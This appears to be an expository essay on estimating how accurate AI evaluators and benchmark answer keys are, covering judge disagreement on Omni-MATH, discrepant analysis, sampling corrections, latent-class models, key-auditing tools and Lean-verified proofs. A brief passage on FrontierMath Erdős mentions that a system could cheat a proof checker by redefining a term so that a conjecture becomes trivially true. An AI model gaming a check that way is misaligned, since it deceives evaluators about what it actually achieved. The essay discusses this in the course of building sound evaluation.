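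Ballon and colleagues conclude that the judges disagreed more on harder problems for every model. The table supports this for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini but not clearly for GPT-5, whose two scores differed by 2.3 points in both the easiest and the hardest quarter. Disagreements in opposite directions also cancel out in these differences. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8%, but its overall scores differ by only 1.1 points, so Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The number of disagreements in each quarter would be a better test, but the paper doesn't give it.

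Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements to see which judge was right. In 14 cases the dataset was at fault, with 11 wrong or incomplete answer keys and 3 badly posed problems. In the other cases where they could blame one judge, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. The paper doesn't break these results down by difficulty, so we can't tell whether judges' errors or faulty keys were more common among the hardest problems.

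On the 14 faulty cases, however, GPT-5 mini, otherwise the better judge, gave the wrong verdict on 9, while Omni-Judge did so on 5. One of these problems asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ such that $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 correctly gave an infinite family that includes these four pairs and others such as (9, 2), for which $81+4=85$ is 5 times $18-1=17$. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted the answer because the family contains the four keyed pairs, but this reasoning is poor because a family that also contained false pairs would pass the same test.

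Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

### The dilemma and its weak points

These problems combine into a dilemma for anyone who wants to know how far to trust an evaluator. It has three premises:

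1. Evaluators matter most on hard cases, because people can check the easy ones themselves.
2. Reference labels are least reliable on hard cases.
3. Accuracy on easy cases doesn't show what accuracy is on hard ones.

If all three are true, people can measure accuracy least reliably where they most need to know it, and reliable measurements elsewhere are not a substitute.

The strength of the first premise depends on what the evaluator is for. For example, an evaluator that misjudges 2% of 950 easy answers and 30% of 50 hard ones makes 19 mistakes on the easy answers and 15 on the hard ones. Someone who only wants fewer mistakes overall then has slightly more to gain from the easy cases. The premise is much stronger for scalable oversight, where the evaluator is meant to judge work that people can't check.

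The second premise fits the biopsies, since the specialists disagreed most about atypia. But the audit of FrontierMath found no more faulty problems in the hardest tier than in the easier ones, and some hard questions have answers that are quick to check. The problem about pairs of integers comes from a US team selection test, yet anyone can confirm in seconds that (9, 2) belongs in the answer and that the key is incomplete. Proof is still needed to confirm that GPT-5's family of pairs includes every solution. For some other questions, including many puzzles, a program can check a complete answer even if it was hard to find.

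A gold set of such questions would have reliable labels, but the evaluator could use the same quick check, so it would probably do better on them than on equally hard questions without one. This raises the third premise again.

Unreliable labels also do less harm if someone measures how unreliable they are. A hard group in which 25% of the labels are known to be wrong can be more informative than one where the error rate could be anything from 0% to 25%. To measure the rate, experts have to determine the right answers for a sample of the cases, which takes much less work than correcting every label. They would also have to check whether the evaluator's verdicts on the mislabelled cases repeat the key's errors.

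The evidence supports the third premise well for levels of accuracy but less well for rankings. When Einhauser and colleagues removed the unclear blood samples, the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst of the four main tests shrank from 12 points to about 5. The two weakest tests stayed in the same order, but the two strongest swapped places by about a point. Easy cases may therefore be enough to identify a clearly inferior evaluator, but they are a poor way to choose between two good ones.

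Easy problems can make the choice of judge look unimportant. On the easiest quarter of Omni-MATH-2, switching judges changed no model's score by more than 3.3 points, while on the hardest quarter it changed Gemini's score by 12 points. A team that had compared the judges only on easy problems could reasonably have picked the cheaper one.

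## Auditing keys and correcting the estimates

Few teams have the resources to solve every question in a gold set again. Rechecking only the cases where the evaluator and the reference label disagree saves work, because one of them must be wrong, but it makes the evaluator look better than it is.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

The table shows two scenarios for a hypothetical evaluator with a true accuracy of 85% on 1,000 cases, 200 of which have wrong labels. In one, the evaluator's errors are independent of the label errors. In the other, it repeats half of the wrong labels.

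| | Independent errors | Evaluator repeats half of the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, evaluator right | 680 | 750 |
| Label right, evaluator wrong | 120 | 50 |
| Label wrong, evaluator right | 170 | 100 |
| Label wrong, evaluator wrong | 30 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy | 71% | 85% |
| Accuracy after rechecking disagreements | 88% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 85% |

If the evaluator's errors are independent of the label errors, experts recheck 290 disagreements and change 170 labels to match the evaluator. They don't recheck the 30 cases where the evaluator agrees with a wrong label, so those still count as correct. The corrected score of 88% is 3 points too high, but much closer to the true accuracy than the original 71%. If the evaluator instead repeats half of the wrong labels, the original score happens to be exactly right, and the recheck makes it 10 points too high.

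After such a recheck, the evaluator gets credit for every wrongly labelled case, either because experts corrected the label or because nobody checked it. If $e$ is the share of wrong labels and $a_s$ is the evaluator's accuracy on soundly labelled cases, its new score is $(1-e)\,a_s + e$, which is never below its true accuracy. This score is closer to the true accuracy than the measured accuracy given by the earlier formula only if the evaluator is right on more than two thirds of the wrongly labelled cases.

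Medical researchers call this method *discrepant analysis*. According to Hadgu's article *Discrepant analysis*, they used it widely for tests that detect infections from the microbe's DNA. The older standard was often to grow the microbe in a culture. A new test that finds infections the culture misses will look inaccurate by comparison, so researchers ran a third test on the samples where the two disagreed. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, endorsed another researcher's demonstration that the method could greatly inflate a test's apparent accuracy.

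The US Food and Drug Administration regulates such tests and tells manufacturers not to report figures revised in this way (*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, 2007). The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, even if the third test is the best available. Some researchers now run the third test but leave the original results unchanged. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system on 55 of 86 disputed results and with the older one on 31. The researchers reported this but reclassified nothing, because the third test can also be wrong and they had run it only on disputed samples.

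Disagreements can still show which of two sources is better. In the independent example, the evaluator was right in 170 disputes and the label in 120, so the evaluator is right more often. The FDA accepts this inference but says that the size of the advantage can't be calculated. That is true for sensitivity and specificity, which depend on how many of the unchecked cases are truly positive. But the difference in accuracy can be calculated exactly, and here it is 50 cases in 1,000, or 5 percentage points.

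The same reasoning helps a team that only has to choose between two evaluators. The team can ignore the labels and recheck only the cases where the evaluators disagree with each other. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the gap in accuracy. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases, and one is right on 65 of those and the other on 35, the first leads by 3 percentage points, although the team still doesn't know how accurate either one is.

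### Correcting the score with a random sample

To estimate accuracy itself, experts also have to recheck some cases where evaluator and label agree. The simplest design is a random sample of all the cases. Let $M$ be the measured accuracy on the whole gold set, and for each of $m$ sampled cases let $v_j$ be the evaluator's verdict, $\ell_j$ the label and $r_j$ the verdict that experts reach on rechecking. The corrected estimate is

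$$\hat{a} = M + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbf{1}[v_j=r_j]-\mathbf{1}[v_j=\ell_j]\Big).$$

A sampled case adds 0 to the sum if its label was right, +1 if the label was wrong and the evaluator right, and −1 if both were wrong. In the independent example, 17% of cases count +1 and 3% count −1, so the correction averages 0.14 and the estimate is 0.71 + 0.14 = 0.85. If the evaluator repeats half of the wrong labels, 10% count +1 and 10% count −1, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.85, which is also correct. Auditors therefore don't need to know in advance whether the evaluator shares the key's mistakes.

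With 200 rechecks, the standard error in the independent example is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20-0.14^2}{200}} \approx 0.030,$$

or 3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way.

This correction is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained but fallible measurements, here the original labels, with a few trusted ones. Including the original labels can make the estimate less precise. With 20% of them wrong, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3 points, while the evaluator's accuracy on the 200 rechecked cases alone has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/200}$, or 2.5 points. If only 5% of the labels were wrong, the corrected estimate would be more precise than the rechecked cases alone, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Later versions of the method give the labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from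 the data. In the example with 20% wrong labels, the best weight is a little over a third, which lowers the standard error to about 2.3 points.

A sample drawn from the whole gold set may contain few hard cases, so it is better to sample within each difficulty group. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the cases that the evaluator will face in use, its overall accuracy there is

$$\hat{a} = \sum_g w_g\,(M_g + \bar{D}_g),$$

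where $M_g$ is measured accuracy in the group and $\bar{D}_g$ the average correction.

In the previous section's example, 25% of the labels in the hard group were wrong. The steady evaluator scored 72.5% there and the declining one 84%. Rechecking would on average add 22.5 points to the steady evaluator's score and subtract 15 from the other's, bringing them to their true accuracies of 95% and 69%. The team can use the same rechecked cases for both evaluators and for any it tests later. With 100 rechecks in the hard group, each estimate has a standard error of almost 5 points. That is too imprecise to separate two good evaluators, but easily precise enough to show that measured accuracy ranked these two in the wrong order.

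For the steady evaluator, the correction varies about three times as much from case to case in the hard group as in the easy group, where only 2% of labels are wrong. If every recheck takes the same time, the team should therefore recheck hard cases at about three times the rate of easy ones. The best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the time per recheck, so if a hard case takes nine times as long, the team should recheck both groups at the same rate.

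The FDA also allows another design, in which experts recheck every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. In the independent example, they would recheck all 290 disagreements and perhaps 100 of the 710 agreements. About 4 of those 100 would be shared errors, which scales up to the 30 that the discrepant method misses. The scaling is needed because each sampled agreement represents 7.1 cases, while each disagreement represents one. An unweighted average over the 390 rechecked cases would put the evaluator's accuracy at about 68%.

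All of these methods assume the recheck is right. If the experts' verdicts were wrong on 5% of cases, independently of the evaluator, the estimate for an evaluator whose true accuracy is 85% would settle at 81.5%, however large the sample. Rechecking replaces the key's error rate with the experts' error rate, so it helps only if the experts' rate is much lower. The experts should work without seeing the label or the evaluator's verdict, so that they don't defer to either.

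Some rechecks will end without a single defensible answer, and dropping those cases changes the mix of easy and hard ones. When a test returns unclear results, the FDA suggests reporting two sets of figures, one counting those results as positive and one counting them as negative. A team could likewise count its unresolved cases once in the evaluator's favour and once against. If 10 of 200 rechecks stay unresolved, the two estimates will be 5 percentage points apart.

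One wrong key can mislabel several answers, so it makes sense to sample questions rather than individual answers. One careful solution is then enough to check every answer to a question, and the margin of error depends mostly on the number of questions sampled. At GPQA's rates, two expert validations for each of 200 questions would cost about \$10,000. Validating research mathematics questions would cost many times more.

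### Estimating error rates without a trusted answer

*Latent-class methods* are meant to avoid the need for an expert recheck. They treat the truth about each case as unknown and the key as another fallible rater, then infer every rater's error rates from how often the raters agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979. A computer starts with the majority verdict on each case as a provisional truth and calculates each rater's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

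A simplified version with three raters needs no computer. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and that their mistakes are independent. If raters $j$ and $k$ have accuracies $p_j$ and $p_k$ and agree on a share $A_{jk}$ of the cases, then

$$2A_{jk}-1 = (2p_j-1)(2p_k-1).$$

With three raters there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, so

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

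Suppose the labels are 80% accurate, the evaluator under test 85%, and a second evaluator 90%. The evaluator under test agrees with the labels 71% of the time and with the second evaluator 78% of the time, and the second evaluator agrees with the labels 74% of the time. For the evaluator under test, the formula gives $0.42\times0.56/0.48 = 0.49$. The square root is 0.7, which corresponds to the assumed accuracy of 85%, and no one has to solve any of the questions to calculate it.

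Now suppose the evaluator under test repeats half of the wrong labels, as in the table above, while the second evaluator's errors stay independent. Of the observed numbers, only the agreement between the evaluator under test and the labels changes, rising from 71% to 85%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the evaluator repeats half of the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
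| Evaluator under test | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Second evaluator | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Reference labels | 80% | 80% | 89% |

The method counts shared mistakes as accuracy. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of the evaluator and the labels, underestimates that of the only independent rater, and ranks the two evaluators in the wrong order. The agreement rates can't be used to detect this, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates perfectly. Adding raters makes it possible to test for some kinds of shared error, but only by making assumptions about the rest. The FDA warns that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well but produce very different estimates, and it recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions.

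In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population gives a two-by-two table of results with three free proportions, so the two tables give six numbers for six unknowns: the rate of disease in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. For an evaluator and a key, the two populations could be answers from a strong AI system and a weak one.

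Hui and Walter's method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. Gold sets of easy and hard questions would be a poor choice of populations, because the evaluator and the key may both be less accurate on the hard ones. The method also still requires the two tests to make independent mistakes, and shared mistakes are the more serious problem for expert questions.

### Tools that flag suspect keys

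To repair a key, and not just allow for its errors, a team has to find the wrong answers. Several groups have built tools that rank questions by how suspicious they look, so that experts can check the most likely errors first.

The tool that Truong and colleagues published in November 2025 flags questions that have low or negative correlations with other questions. If a single ability underlies a model's total score, the chance of success on each question rises with that ability. Models that get one question right should therefore do better than average on the others, and success on one question can't be negatively correlated with success on another. A wrong key breaks this pattern because strong models often match it less than weak ones do.

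Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of faulty questions, faults were confirmed in 42 of the 50, or 84%. That figure includes questions whose key was right but whose automatic grader rejected correct answers, for instance by accepting "\$7" but not "\$7.00".

Precision at the top of a list is also a poor measure of how many errors the tool misses. In the GSM8K arithmetic set, earlier annotators had marked 88 of the 997 questions as invalid, so even a perfect list of 50 would leave out 38 of them. Truong and colleagues found that their signals caught many faulty questions early and fewer later, and that different signals caught different faults. A valid question can also look suspicious if it tests a skill that the others don't. The tool works best with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations,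 which is more than many new question sets have.

Correlation is least useful on questions that every model misses, because the scores on those questions don't vary. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* had to leave 27 cases out of its statistical test because every ordinary language model rejected the keyed answer, so the researchers read them by hand. Such questions could make up a large part of a new expert set.

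Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, looked for faulty questions using the probabilities that models assign to the answer options. They replaced all the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. The keyed answer should then be obvious, so a question is suspect if models still prefer a city. Using three small models, they flagged 30 questions in four benchmarks of mostly general knowledge and common sense. Human reviewers dismissed 21 of these as side effects of the method, which left 9 with possible faults. Of the 21 dismissed questions, 15 asked which option did *not* fit a description, so a city name was a valid answer.

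For an outside check, Song and Park used 373 MMLU questions that experts had already examined for *Are We Done with MMLU?*. The experts had found errors in 9 of them. The city test flagged 2 questions, both faulty, so it found 22% of the errors. Combining it with an AI model's opinion of each question raised this to 4 of the 9, or 44%, but also flagged 7 sound questions. These percentages are very rough because there were only 9 errors to find. The 95% interval for 4 out of 9 runs from about 14% to 79%, and Song and Park call the exact values directional.

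The city test may also do worse on expert questions, because an expert's mistake usually looks like a plausible answer, while a corrupted option or a key from the wrong question may look no more plausible than a city. For example, if a chemist has keyed 3 stereoisomers where there are 4, any model will choose "3" over "Lisbon".

AI models can also review questions directly. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, each with its key and some sample responses, and report that it identified invalid questions with 98% precision. About 30 of the questions were invalid, but 93% of those had only a grading problem, which leaves about one ambiguous question and one wrong key. The result shows that a model can detect when a grader has rejected a correct answer, but it is little evidence that a model can find a wrong key, even in school arithmetic.

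*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports 95% precision for its 200 most suspicious questions. GPT-5.4 again decided which labels were wrong. The researchers thought GPQA Diamond was too hard to judge without expertise, so they assumed all its keys were right instead of having GPT-5.4 check them. The 95% figure is therefore not evidence of how well the method finds errors in expert-level questions. Judging by GPT-5.4's verdicts on the flagged and unflagged questions, the full list of flags also caught only about 56% of the doubtful labels.

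To estimate a key's error rate, experts can recheck every question a tool flags and a random sample of the rest, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all questions. A poor tool makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### When the auditing models are also being scored

Suppose an AI model flags the keys it disagrees with, experts review only those keys, and the team then uses the corrected set to score the same model. This is discrepant analysis again, with the model in place of the new medical test. The corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it, and any mistakes it shares with the key stay hidden. The FDA rejects the medical equivalent, in which a new test's result helps decide which patients get further checks, because the resulting standard is likely to favour the new test.

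The experts' own mistakes can add to the bias. In the independent example, the evaluator disputed 120 labels that were right. If its arguments persuaded the experts on 12 of those, its score after the recheck would rise from 88% to 89.2%. Another evaluator that had judged all 12 correctly would lose 1.2 points. The new keys in HLE-Verified may favour AI models in this way.

Leaving the scored model out of the audit is a partial remedy. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, GPT-5.4 judged the flagged questions and was also one of the 114 models whose answers were used to flag them. When the researchers removed its answers and repeated the analysis, the ranking of suspect questions hardly changed, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. So GPT-5.4 wasn't simply confirming its own answers. But the other 113 models may make the same mistakes as GPT-5.4, and the researchers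 acknowledge that their test can't rule this out.

A team can protect human reviewers from some of this influence by mixing the flagged questions with randomly chosen ones and not telling the reviewers which are which. The reviewers then have no reason to assume that a key is wrong just because they were asked to check it. The randomly chosen questions also provide the sample needed to correct the evaluators' scores.

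### Answers that do not rest on expert opinion

In some fields, a team can establish the truth without asking another expert. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this for mathematics, using a set of problems that has no answer key. The set consists of 68 conjectures, mostly posed by Paul Erdős, that nobody had settled by August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language in which a small program, the kernel, can check every step of a proof.

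A second program confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, adds no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes the kernel when rechecked from scratch. Otherwise a system could cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures in the main test and 5 over all attempts. The four other models tested settled none. Reviewers didn't need to read the proofs to know they were valid. If each keyed answer in FrontierMath had come with such a proof, a slip in a long calculation could not have got into the key.

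People still have to trust the kernel and the checking software, and check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Volunteers and researchers had already written 50 of the 68 formal statements for a public collection. A program translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, checked each translation. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system tackled an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. The system proved the claim for one meaning and disproved it for another, and the claim is still open for a third. A formal statement removes the ambiguity by choosing one meaning, which may not be the one the author intended.

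Other ways to check open problems are weaker. Adamczewski and Bloom point to an earlier Epoch AI set in which a custom program tests each proposed solution. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems from the set because their programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. Another project had 30 expert referees read 39 written proofs. This reintroduces expert judgement, and the refereeing has to be repeated for every new AI system.

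Formal proof could supply very reliable labels for testing evaluators. A team could show an evaluator an ordinary written answer and take the label from a formal proof that the evaluator never sees. But a failed proof attempt gives no label, so 63 of the 68 conjectures still can't be used. Only questions that someone can both solve and translate into Lean will get labels, and Lean still lacks basic definitions or standard results for many areas of mathematics. An evaluator's accuracy on these questions may not hold for the rest of mathematics.

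Calculations in the natural sciences sometimes allow a similar check. A program can list and count every stereoisomer of the acid in the first section's example. This avoids the chemist's slip, but not a misreading of the question.

Elsewhere, people can check a judgment against later outcomes. The FDA accepts following patients over time as part of a reference standard, and other sciences can use repeated experiments or predictions that come true. In the study of breast biopsies, later cancers could in principle have shown whether the panel or the other pathologists judged better. But outcomes arrive slowly and are often ambiguous. Most women with abnormal cells never develop cancer, so a patient staying healthy doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong. Treatment also changes the outcome.

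Many expert questions cannot be settled by a formal proof or a later outcome. No experiment will show which syllables in a Hebrew psalm were closed in a historical pronunciation, or whether a court should have read a statute differently. The same is true of much of history, law, philosophy and literary scholarship, and of medical questions about best practice where no trial has compared the options. Rechecking these answers can only replace one expert's opinion with the opinions of several, and if those experts all learned from the same textbook, they may all repeat its mistake.
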